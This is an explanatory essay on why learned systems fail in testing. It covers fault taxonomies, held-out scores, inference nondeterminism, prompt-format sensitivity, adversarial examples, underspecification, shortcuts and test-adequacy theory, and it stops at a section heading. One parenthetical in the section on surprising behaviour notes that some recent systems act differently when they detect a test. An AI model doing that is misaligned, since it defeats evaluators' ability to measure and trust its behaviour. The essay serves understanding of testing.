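# Why machine learning systems fail unexpectedly in tests, and what the failures say about the tests

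## Faults, failures and tests of learned systems

In machine learning, a training procedure derives from examples how a program should map inputs to outputs, so programmers do not have to write the rules. Developers test these systems before release, as they test other software, but a system may answer thousands of test inputs correctly and then fail on one that looks ordinary. Engineers want to know what caused such a failure and how to repair it. Philosophers of science have long asked, more generally, what one can conclude from a failed test. Research on testing machine learning is fairly young. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) covers 144 papers on the subject, 85% of which had appeared since 2016. Most of the vocabulary comes from conventional software testing, which is older, and a very small program is enough to introduce it.

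### A program with one wrong comparison

Suppose a bus company charges 10 euros for a ticket and 5 euros for a child under 12. That sentence can serve as a *specification*, a statement of what a program has to do. The *program* is the list of instructions that a computer follows to do it:

```
def fare(age):
    if age <= 12: return 5
    return 10
```

The second line returns 5 if the age is at most 12, and the third returns 10 otherwise. The programmer typed "less than or equal to" where the specification requires "less than", so twelve-year-olds are charged 5 instead of 10.

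A *test case* is an input together with the output that the specification requires for it, and a *test set* is a collection of test cases. A tester who tries the ages 4, 30 and 70 gets 5, 10 and 10, all correct. If the tester adds the age 12, the program returns 5 where it should return 10. This is a *failure*, an observed output or action that departs from the requirement. The *fault* is the defect that causes the failure, here one superfluous character in the second line. The fault was present during the first three tests too, but none of them could expose it. (Theories of test adequacy try to settle when a set of tests is thorough enough.)

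A test also needs something to decide that 5 is the wrong answer for a twelve-year-old. Testers call this the *oracle*, and it may be an answer key, a second program or a person. In a unit test, which is a short automated check of one piece of code, the oracle is the line that compares the expected output with the actual one, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) illustrates.

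This is about as easy as testing gets. The specification defines the right answer for every possible age. If the oracle is correct, a single failure proves there is a fault. The fault is also in a specific place, so the programmer can delete one character from the second line and run the four tests again.

### Training and the held-out score

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads chest X-rays and reports whether the patient has pneumonia. Nobody knows how to write a rule for this in terms of pixel brightness, so the developers take 100,000 X-rays from the hospital's archive, each labeled "pneumonia" or "clear" based on a radiologist's report. They set aside 10,000 at random and keep the other 90,000 as *training data*.

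The *model* is a formula that turns the pixels of a film into a probability of pneumonia. It contains millions of adjustable numbers, the *parameters*. The *loss* measures how far the model's output lies from the label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a film with pneumonia, the loss is then 0.11 if the model put the probability of pneumonia at 90%, and 2.30 if it put it at 10%. Training starts from random parameter values. The training program takes a small batch of films, calculates in which direction each parameter would have to move to lower the loss, moves all of them slightly and goes on to the next batch, usually passing through the whole collection many times. Written out, it looks for parameters θ that make the average

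$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

small, where $x_i$ is a film, $y_i$ its label, $h_\theta(x_i)$ the model's output and $\ell$ the loss on that one film. Nothing in this expression refers to lungs. It refers to 90,000 films and their labels, and to nothing else.

A low training loss is weak evidence that the model will do well on new patients, because a model with millions of parameters can nearly memorise its training films. The developers therefore kept 10,000 films out of training as a *held-out test set*. The model's score on these films estimates how well it does on new cases. Suppose it gets 9,500 of the 10,000 right, or 95%.

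It is worth being exact about what this 95% estimates. Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model $h$ as the probability that its answer $h(x)$ matches the true answer $c(x)$ when $x$ comes from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of future data:

$$E(h)=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)=c(x)]$$

Nobody can measure this directly. What the developers can measure is the share of correct answers on $m$ test examples,

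$$\hat{E}(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}\big(h(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the 10,000 films are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$, statistics gives a tight link between the two. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.95\times0.05/10{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points, so the true rate very probably lies between 94.6% and 95.4%.

The films came from one hospital's archive, so the results apply only to similar films, from the same mix of patients and machines. A poll of 10,000 voters in one city gives an excellent estimate for that city but none for the next one, and polling more voters in the first city would not change that. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that held-out testing shows how well a method generalises to new data from the same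 distribution, but guarantees nothing about behaviour in deployment.

Suppose a second hospital installs the classifier. Radiologists there check its first 1,000 films and find it wrong on 220. At the old error rate they would have expected about 50 errors, give or take 14, so chance cannot explain the difference.

### What changes for the tester

The X-ray classifier has examples instead of a specification like the one for the bus fare. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) illustrates the difference with two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its description cites the section of the tax code that determines the answer. The other transcribes speech, and its description, "Return the text spoken within the audio file", doesn't define when a transcript is correct or good enough. Developers turn to machine learning because they cannot write the first kind of description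 for the task. Kästner also cautions that complete, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable components. I think this caution deserves weight, since it means the difference from conventional testing is partly one of degree.

In place of a specification, the tester has the labels. As Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, puts it, the data is the oracle, and the data does not always represent the problem correctly. If the radiologist who wrote the report missed a patch of pneumonia, the test will count a correct answer from the classifier as an error. (Software engineers call the difficulty of finding a trustworthy oracle the oracle problem.)

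A wrong answer from the classifier also can't be traced to a single place in the model. The code that runs the model multiplies and adds, and it does so correctly even on the films the model misreads. Practically all the parameters contribute to every answer, so no single parameter is at fault the way the extra character was in the fare program. The developers can retrain the model with other data or settings, but that also changes its answers on other films. Zhang and colleagues list three components in which a tester may have to search for the fault: the data, the learning program (the code that the developers wrote to train the model) and the framework (the library of ready-made routines that this code uses). Errors pass from one component to another and may grow or cancel out on the way.

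Some errors are expected because some films are ambiguous. Two patients can have nearly identical films when only one has pneumonia, and no rule that looks at the film alone can be right about both. Each of the 500 misread films is a failure in the sense defined above, though perhaps nobody made a mistake. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) therefore says that one or a few incorrect results do not necessarily indicate a bug, unlike in traditional software.

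Whether a failure implies a fault depends on how a fault is defined. Zhang and colleagues count any imperfection that makes a system depart from the required conditions. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, also require that the behaviour be inadequate for the task and that its root cause be a human error in development or training. For a learned system, it is convenient to define a fault as any defect in code, data, training or design that causes a failure. Under this definition, an unavoidable misreading of an ambiguous film is a failure without a fault.

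Single errors prove little, so testers look at rates, but a rate can hide where the errors fall. Rostamzadeh and colleagues observe that each example in a test set is in effect a separate test, and that accuracy gives them all equal weight, so a system with 99% accuracy may still have severe weaknesses in the remaining 1%. Suppose that 300 of the classifier's 500 errors fell on films from one portable machine, which took only 400 of the 10,000 films. The classifier's accuracy would still be 95%, but it would be wrong on three-quarters of the films from that machine.

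### Where developers have found faults

The best-known classification of faults in deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, predates the current generation of language models. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues published it in 2019 as *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They read 1,059 items from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, and Stack Overflow, where they ask each other questions, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Their taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five groups.

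One group of faults concerns the structure of the model, such as too many layers or an unsuitable type of layer. Another concerns the shape and format of the arrays of numbers that pass through the model. The largest group, training, includes poor or scarce data, wrong labels, mistakes in preparing the data, an unsuitable loss function and badly chosen settings. It also includes faults in the testing itself, such as a wrong split between training and test data. The last two groups, misuse of the graphics processors that do the computing and misuse of the framework's functions, are more like conventional programming errors.

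Some of these faults are nearly as easy to trace as the one in the fare program. Jahangirova and colleagues describe a model that predicted zero whenever the true value was negative. Its last layer applied a function that turns every negative number into zero, so the developer only had to replace that function. Other faults give no such sign. An interviewee in the 2019 study had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and recalled that it "actually was a silent bug and it was running".

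The faults the researchers found depended heavily on where they looked. Insufficient training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never on the websites, and wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once online. Arrays of the wrong shape, however, came up 21 times online and 5 times in the interviews. Humbatova and colleagues suggest that the sources differ because asking a question on Stack Overflow does not usually solve a problem with training. When they showed the finished taxonomy to 21 other developers, 95% had met problems with training data, and 78% of those who rated the effort of finding and fixing these problems called it high. Only 24% had met a missing, redundant or wrong layer.

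Later work gives reasons to treat such counts with care. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 305 faults from five published collections of supposedly real deep learning faults. Only 47 used realistic data and matched their original source in code, repair and training data. After relaxing the data conditions for faults that concern only array shapes, they tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. Because training involves chance, they ran each faulty and each repaired version 20 times. In nine cases from one collection, the repair made no statistically significant difference to performance. A programmer may need an experiment to confirm the diagnosis of a learned system, rather than the one extra run that is enough for the fare program.

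Researchers have since studied faults in agents, systems in which a language model plans steps and calls other software to carry them out. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source projects and sorted them into 34 types. The largest of their four groups, with 155 faults, was infrastructure, which included incompatible software versions, failed installations and poor error handling. Many of the faults in these systems are evidently in the ordinary code around the model. But the sample came entirely from GitHub, and the 2019 interviews showed that such records can miss much about data and training.

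### Four places to look

At the second hospital, the cause of the 220 misread films may lie in any of four places.

1. The learning method. Training keeps whatever pattern lowers the loss, and in the first hospital's films a marking left by a particular machine may have gone along with pneumonia. Training again in the same way on the same kind of films would then tend to produce the same trouble.

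2. The trained model. The method and the data may be adequate, and this particular set of parameters an unlucky one. A second run from a different random start might have scored 95% as well and have coped with the new films.

3. The test. Films of the same patient may have ended up in both the training data and the held-out set, so that 95% was too high even for the first hospital. Or the check at the second hospital may be at fault, if its radiologists apply a different standard for mild cases.

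4. A mismatch between the test and the use. The 95% may be perfectly accurate for the first hospital, while the second has older machines or sicker patients. Engineers call the inputs that a system meets in use, with the frequency of each, its *operational distribution*, and here that distribution differs from the one behind the test.

The remedy depends on the cause and may be a change of method, another training run, a better test, or films from the second hospital. The causes can also occur together. In the collections that Jahangirova and colleagues examined, a reported bug involved 1.8 separate faults on average, and one involved 13.

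## Why a learned system surprises its testers

Suppose the radiologists at the second hospital keep a list of puzzling results from the classifier. It labeled one film "pneumonia" on Monday and "clear" on Tuesday, though nobody had changed the film or the model. It gave another film a different label after a technician saved it with a change in brightness too small for any radiologist to see. It mislabels films from an old portable machine far more often than 5% of the time. Each case shows a different property, which a tester has to look for in a different way, though a radiologist might call the classifier "unpredictable" in all three.

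If repeated runs on one input give different outputs, the system is *nondeterministic*. If a change to the input that should make no difference changes the output, the system is *sensitive* to that change. With the portable machine, the trouble is behaviour on a new kind of input that the held-out score did not foretell. Such behaviour often goes back to *underspecification*, the state in which many different models do equally well on the held-out test set and differ elsewhere. (Some recent systems also behave differently when they detect a test, which is a separate problem.)

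### The same input, a different output

A language model writes its text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it calculates a score $z_i$. The software around the model converts the scores into probabilities

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws the next token at random with these probabilities. The number $T$ is the *temperature*. The lower it is, the more of the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and at temperature zero the software makes no draw and simply takes that token. Much of the variation that users notice comes from the draw, and developers put it there on purpose. Without it, the same prompt should produce the same text every time. In practice it often doesn't, and the reason lies in how computers add.

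A computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. If it kept three, 1,230 plus 23.4 would come to 1,250, and the other 3.4 would be lost. The order of additions can therefore change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in random orders and produces 102 different sums.

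Every score $z_i$ comes from very long sums, which a graphics processor divides among many cores. A server also collects requests from several users into a *batch* and processes them together. Each core can do whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. The order of the additions for the same request can therefore depend on how busy the server is, and when the order changes, the scores differ in their last digits. Usually the output stays the same, but if two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, their ranking may switch. The model calculates each token from the text before it, so everything after the changed token may differ too.

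Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in a language model's outputs to rounding and batching together. Rounding makes the order of the arithmetic matter, and that order changes with the batch, which depends on what other customers send. Many engineers had blamed the cores, which do not always finish in the same order, but the lab rejects this explanation for the normal running of a language model. One matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave results identical to the last bit, and a server that receives exactly the same batch computes exactly the same outputs. *GYROval* (2026), which quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that temperature zero is not fully deterministic, differs from the lab in attributing the variation to batching rather than to floating-point arithmetic.

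To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a language model with openly available parameters, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the texts shared the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then replaced the routines that do the sums with *batch-invariant* ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This makes the diagnosis convincing, although the experiment covers only one prompt and one model.

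A simple measure of nondeterminism is the share of pairs of runs that agree. If output $j$ occurs $n_j$ times in $N$ runs, it is

$$A=\frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

$A$ is below 8% for the complete Feynman texts but 98% for the 103rd token alone. A tester who asked only for the city would have found no disagreement at that token, because Queens is part of New York City. So the tester has to decide which differences count. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by repeating multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

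In longer tasks, these differences can change the score. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites results from Yuan and colleagues, who in 2025 ran models with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, varied by up to 9%, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. For models that write out long reasoning, the outputs diverged on almost every problem within about the first 100 tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities varied negligibly near 0 and 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. This fits the explanation above, because near-ties for first place can only occur when no token has a probability close to 1.

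*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes prompts that produce one text when run alone and another in a batch. Batch-invariant routines are slower (in one of Thinking Machines Lab's trials, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26), and according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, they remain tied to one processor architecture. Fixing the *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, doesn't solve the problem because the seed affects the draws but not the rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

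Running a model at temperature zero can also bias its score, and *GYROval* cites Miller's warning about this. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a true-or-false question a probability of 60%. It will be right in 60% of runs at temperature 1 and in all runs at temperature zero.

Testers can expose nondeterminism by repeating the same inputs while the load on the server varies as it does in use. On an otherwise idle machine, a prompt repeated 1,000 times may well produce the same text every time. Adding inputs to the held-out test set would not expose nondeterminism, because the test normally runs each input once. At the second hospital, rounding could explain the film whose label changed between Monday and Tuesday if its probability lay almost exactly on the line between the two labels. But rounding could not explain 220 errors in 1,000 films, because hardly any films would lie that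 close to the line.

### The format of a question

To test for sensitivity, the tester changes the input without changing the correct answer. With language models, this can be as simple as writing "PASSAGE:" instead of "Passage:" before a text, or labeling the answer choices with Roman numerals instead of letters.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates such variants by changing capitals, separators, spaces and numbering. If $m(p_i)$ is a model's accuracy on a task in format $p_i$, their measure is the *spread*

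$$\max_i m(p_i)-\min_i m(p_i)$$

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" sampled 10 prompt formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. Several tasks had spreads above 70, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Spreads were still large for larger models, for models with extra training in following instructions, and for prompts with more worked examples.

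The format could also change which of two models scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% probability that another format would reverse their order by at least 2 points. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant on 1,000 examples. Two careful teams could therefore have published opposite rankings, each supported by statistically significant results. They also could not have agreed on a best format beforehand, because a format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

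Those models are now several generations old. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that the more capable model was less sensitive to format but still affected by it. Both have since been superseded, so it is hard to say how much further sensitivity has declined. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt.

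*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five kinds of instruction about the form of the answer, for a total of 140,000 outputs. Sensitivity to these instructions differed sharply between models. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could parse the answer, so part of the sensitivity comes from how the model and scorer interact. A model may have produced the right answer in a form that the program could not read.

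Rewording a prompt can also change test results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million instances, in which paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in language models' writing, compared six wordings of its prompt. Between pairs of wordings, the rank correlation of the models' scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean that both wordings put the models in the same order.

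A tester who adds 10,000 questions in the original format learns the accuracy for that format very precisely but learns nothing about other formats. To expose this kind of sensitivity, the tester has to sample formats as well as questions. Even then, the worst format may be one that nobody tried, so Sclar and colleagues treat the spread from 10 formats as a lower bound.

### Patterns that people cannot see

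Engineers can search directly for the most damaging small change to an image. The calculation that training uses to lower the loss can also show whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value to raise the loss. Shifting every pixel slightly in that direction can produce an *adversarial example*, a picture that looks unchanged to people but that the classifier labels incorrectly.

The usual measure is *robust accuracy*. In the notation used earlier for held-out accuracy, with $\Delta$ for the set of permitted changes,

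$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{I}\big(h(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big)$$

A classifier counts as correct on a picture only if it labels the picture correctly under every permitted change. Testers cannot try every change, so failing to find one that causes a wrong label does not prove that none exists.

Researchers had mostly regarded adversarial examples as aberrations, which they put down to the enormous number of possible images or to chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the label but that people cannot perceive. A *feature* in their sense is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

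$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0$$

It is *robust* if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two, because both lower the loss.

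In their central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they chose a different class, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the photograph to that class, and then made that class its label in the training data. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called horses. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on the original test photographs with their correct labels.

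If the small changes had been meaningless noise, the new classifier should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. It scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original photographs. In a harder test, every training image in a class received the same wrong label (every dog was labeled a cat, for example), so a classifier that relied on what a person can see in the pictures would consistently give the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. On a larger collection, a restricted version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% in the first test and 64.4% in the harder one.

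The harder version, which uses fixed wrong labels, is better evidence because the visible content should lower the accuracy. When the wrong labels are random, a little visible information can leak into them, and Goh showed that this leak accounts for a small part of the accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues also removed most non-robust features from a training set, and a classifier trained on it in the ordinary way withstood attacks much better. They concluded that the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, since both have probably learned the same imperceptible patterns.

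Imperceptible patterns may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit such patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) calls for stronger evidence that non-robust features are useful, namely that a model can learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation. Superposition is the overlap that results when a network represents more features than it has neurons. Philosophers have also joined the debate, for instance in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

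Only a deliberate search for changes that make the classifier fail reveals this weakness. A bigger held-out test set would not have revealed it. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the bigger set would even have hidden it, because the imperceptible patterns also predict the labels of the held-out photographs, so a classifier that relies on them scores higher.

### Equal scores, different models

The films from the portable machine are a different problem, since nobody altered them. Let $R(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ on the distribution that the training and held-out films came from, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that the training could in principle return. The models whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best form the set

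$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon=\Big\{h\in\mathcal{F}:\;R(h)\le\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R(g)+\varepsilon\Big\}$$

In practice, developers estimate $R$ by the held-out error. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out error.

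These models may disagree elsewhere because other hospitals may have kinds of film that practically never occur at the first. Suppose two of the models are each wrong on 5% of the first hospital's films. They agree whenever both are right, so they can disagree on at most 10% of those films. But a kind of film that practically never occurs there adds practically nothing to either error rate, so the test puts no limit on how often the two models disagree about it. Such films add practically nothing to the training loss either, so which model training produces depends on accidents such as the random starting values of the parameters.

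D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the point with a standard epidemic model. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this rate. A disease with β = 0.4 that lasts 10 days grows at 0.3, as does one with β = 1.3 that lasts one day. Both fit the first weeks equally well, yet by the usual formula for the peak, 40% of the population would be ill at once in the first case and 3% in the second. An independent measurement of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two, but more data from the same early weeks would not.

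For deep learning, the researchers trained the same kind of model many times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. After checking that the held-out scores were nearly equal, they applied *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe particular behaviour. These tests compared subgroups, used data that differed from the training data in a known way, or changed one detail of an input and observed the output.

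One group had 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The stress tests used photographs with artificial corruptions at their highest strength, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test of the 50 classifiers | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
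| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The classifiers' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A developer could not have used held-out scores to pick the classifiers that did well on corrupted photographs, because the two sets of scores showed little correlation. A larger model trained on far more data was more accurate on all of these tests, but the accuracy of its 30 versions still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on photographs with changed contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

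The medical results support the same conclusion, but with less data. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera not in the training data than on the standard test set, although there were only 287 such images. Ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions varied in how well they performed on different skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

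Researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% for accuracy. The researchers then measured how closely each version's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlations ran from 0.26 to 0.51. The accuracy scores don't show this difference, which would matter to an employer who used such a model to process job applications.

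These experiments also suggest how to tell a fault of the method from an unlucky training run. The developers of the X-ray classifier could train it ten more times with different seeds and run all ten versions on the second hospital's 1,000 films. If every version misreads about 220, the cause probably lies in the data, the method or the check, and another training run will not help. If the errors range from 60 to 300, the training procedure does not determine how well a version reads these films, and the developers should add data or constraints that do. They could also choose the best of the ten, but they would then need fresh films to measure its accuracy.

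The evidence from newer language models is milder, though most of it comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each size. Most runs trained very similarly, with some outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds gave to the next token. After diverging, the larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was least reliable on rare words.

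In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three seeds gave similar results on most tests of grammar. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.02, but in a tenth of the conditions the gap was 0.16 or more. A tester who looked only at typical cases would miss these larger gaps. The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues would be hard to repeat on the largest current models, because 50 training runs cost 50 times as much as one.

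### Shortcuts

One can often say what the models in $\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon$ do differently. For example, models with the same score may rely to different degrees on a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training and held-out data but isn't the rule the developers wanted.

In natural language inference, for example, a model receives two sentences and has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. "The nurse laughed" follows from "The nurse laughed and the lawyer left". In the training data, a second sentence that repeats words from the first tends to follow from it, so a model can lower its loss by answering "follows" whenever the words overlap, without using the grammar. This rule fails when the first sentence is "The lawyer behind the nurse laughed" and the second is "The nurse laughed". Every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the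 lawyer laughed, not the nurse. A stress test called HANS consists of pairs constructed so that the overlap rule no longer works.

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT on this task 100 times with different seeds. On the held-out pairs closest to the training data, all 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their scores on HANS varied much more, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07. A developer who chose the version with the best held-out score would therefore have had almost no better chance of getting one that did well on HANS than by choosing at random. All the versions had the same architecture and data, so neither forces a model to rely on the shortcut as heavily as the worst versions did.

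Sometimes the data do force a model to rely on a shortcut. Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a skin cancer classifier relied strongly on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show. If so, a model that ignores the ink cannot reach the best possible held-out score. Retraining with another random seed would probably not help then, and the developers would need photographs without ink.

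*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) attributes similar behaviour to large language models that compare two entities. Held-out data of the original kind are of little use for finding such shortcuts, however many examples the tester adds, because in most new sentence pairs with a high overlap the second sentence will again follow from the first, and most new photographs of suspicious spots will again have ink on them.

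## When a set of tests counts as adequate

The fare program passed three tests even though it charged every twelve-year-old the wrong price. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs, but never their absence. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, read the remark as an argument against relying on testing at all. Developers still test their programs, though, and to decide when to stop they need a *test adequacy criterion*, a rule that determines whether, or to what degree, a set of tests is thorough enough.

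### When passing the tests proves correctness

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart were more hopeful than Dijkstra. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), they proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. This is obvious for a very small program. If the bus company sells tickets only to people aged 0 to 120, a tester can try all 121 ages, and a program that gets them all right is correct. Goodenough and Gerhart looked for conditions under which a smaller set of tests would also prove a program correct.

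Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes their definitions in logical notation. Let $D$ be the set of possible inputs, and let $OK(d)$ mean that the program gives the right output for the input $d$. A test $T$ is a subset of $D$, and it is successful if $OK(t)$ holds for every $t$ in $T$. A criterion $C$ admits some of these subsets as tests and rejects the others. It is *reliable* for a given program if all the tests it admits have the same result:

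$$C(T_1)\wedge C(T_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\big(\text{successful}(T_1)\Leftrightarrow\text{successful}(T_2)\big)$$

It is *valid* for the program if, whenever the program goes wrong on some input, the criterion admits at least one test that fails:

$$\neg OK(d)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists T\,\big(C(T)\wedge\neg\,\text{successful}(T)\big)$$

The theorem is that if a criterion is both reliable and valid, a single successful test that it admits proves the program correct. If the program were wrong on some input, the criterion would admit a test that fails, since it is valid. Since it is also reliable, every other test it admits would fail too, which contradicts the successful test.

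The fare program shows how hard it is to meet both conditions. The criterion "any one age" is valid, because a test with the age 12 fails, but it isn't reliable, because a test with the age 4 succeeds. The criterion "any ages over 20" is reliable but not valid, because all such tests succeed. "Any set that includes the age 12" is both, so it always exposes the fault, but a tester would have to know about the fault to know that it is the right criterion. If another programmer had typed `age <= 10`, so that eleven-year-olds paid the full fare, the same criterion would no longer be reliable, because a test with the age 12 alone would succeed and a test with the ages 11 and 12 would fail.

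Goodenough and Gerhart noted that using their theorem in practice depends on showing that a test is reliable. They also gave examples in which running every statement, or even every path through a program, was not enough. A year later, Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no computable method can produce, for every program, a set of tests that is sure to expose an error if there is one. Roughly, such a method would let us decide mechanically whether any given program is correct, which the theory of computation shows is impossible.

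Zhu and colleagues credit *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) with the observation that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. This follows from the definitions. If a criterion is not valid for a program, the program goes wrong on some input, yet every test that the criterion admits succeeds. Tests that all succeed have the same result, so the criterion is reliable. A tester who establishes only one of these properties has therefore learned very little, since even an absurd criterion has at least one.

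The theorem is still of some use when testers are willing to assume something about the program. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, accepts that the general problem has no solution and considers only control structures with a finite number of states. Bougé discusses a more common assumption, the *uniformity hypothesis*: the tester divides the inputs into groups and assumes that if the program handles one member of a group correctly, it handles them all correctly. With the groups "under 12" and "12 and over", passing tests at ages 4 and 30 would prove the fare program correct. The proof would be valid, but its conclusion would be false because the program treats 12 differently from 30, so the second group isn't uniform. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, describes such hypotheses as expressing the gap between passing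 a test and being correct.

### Stopping rules and degrees

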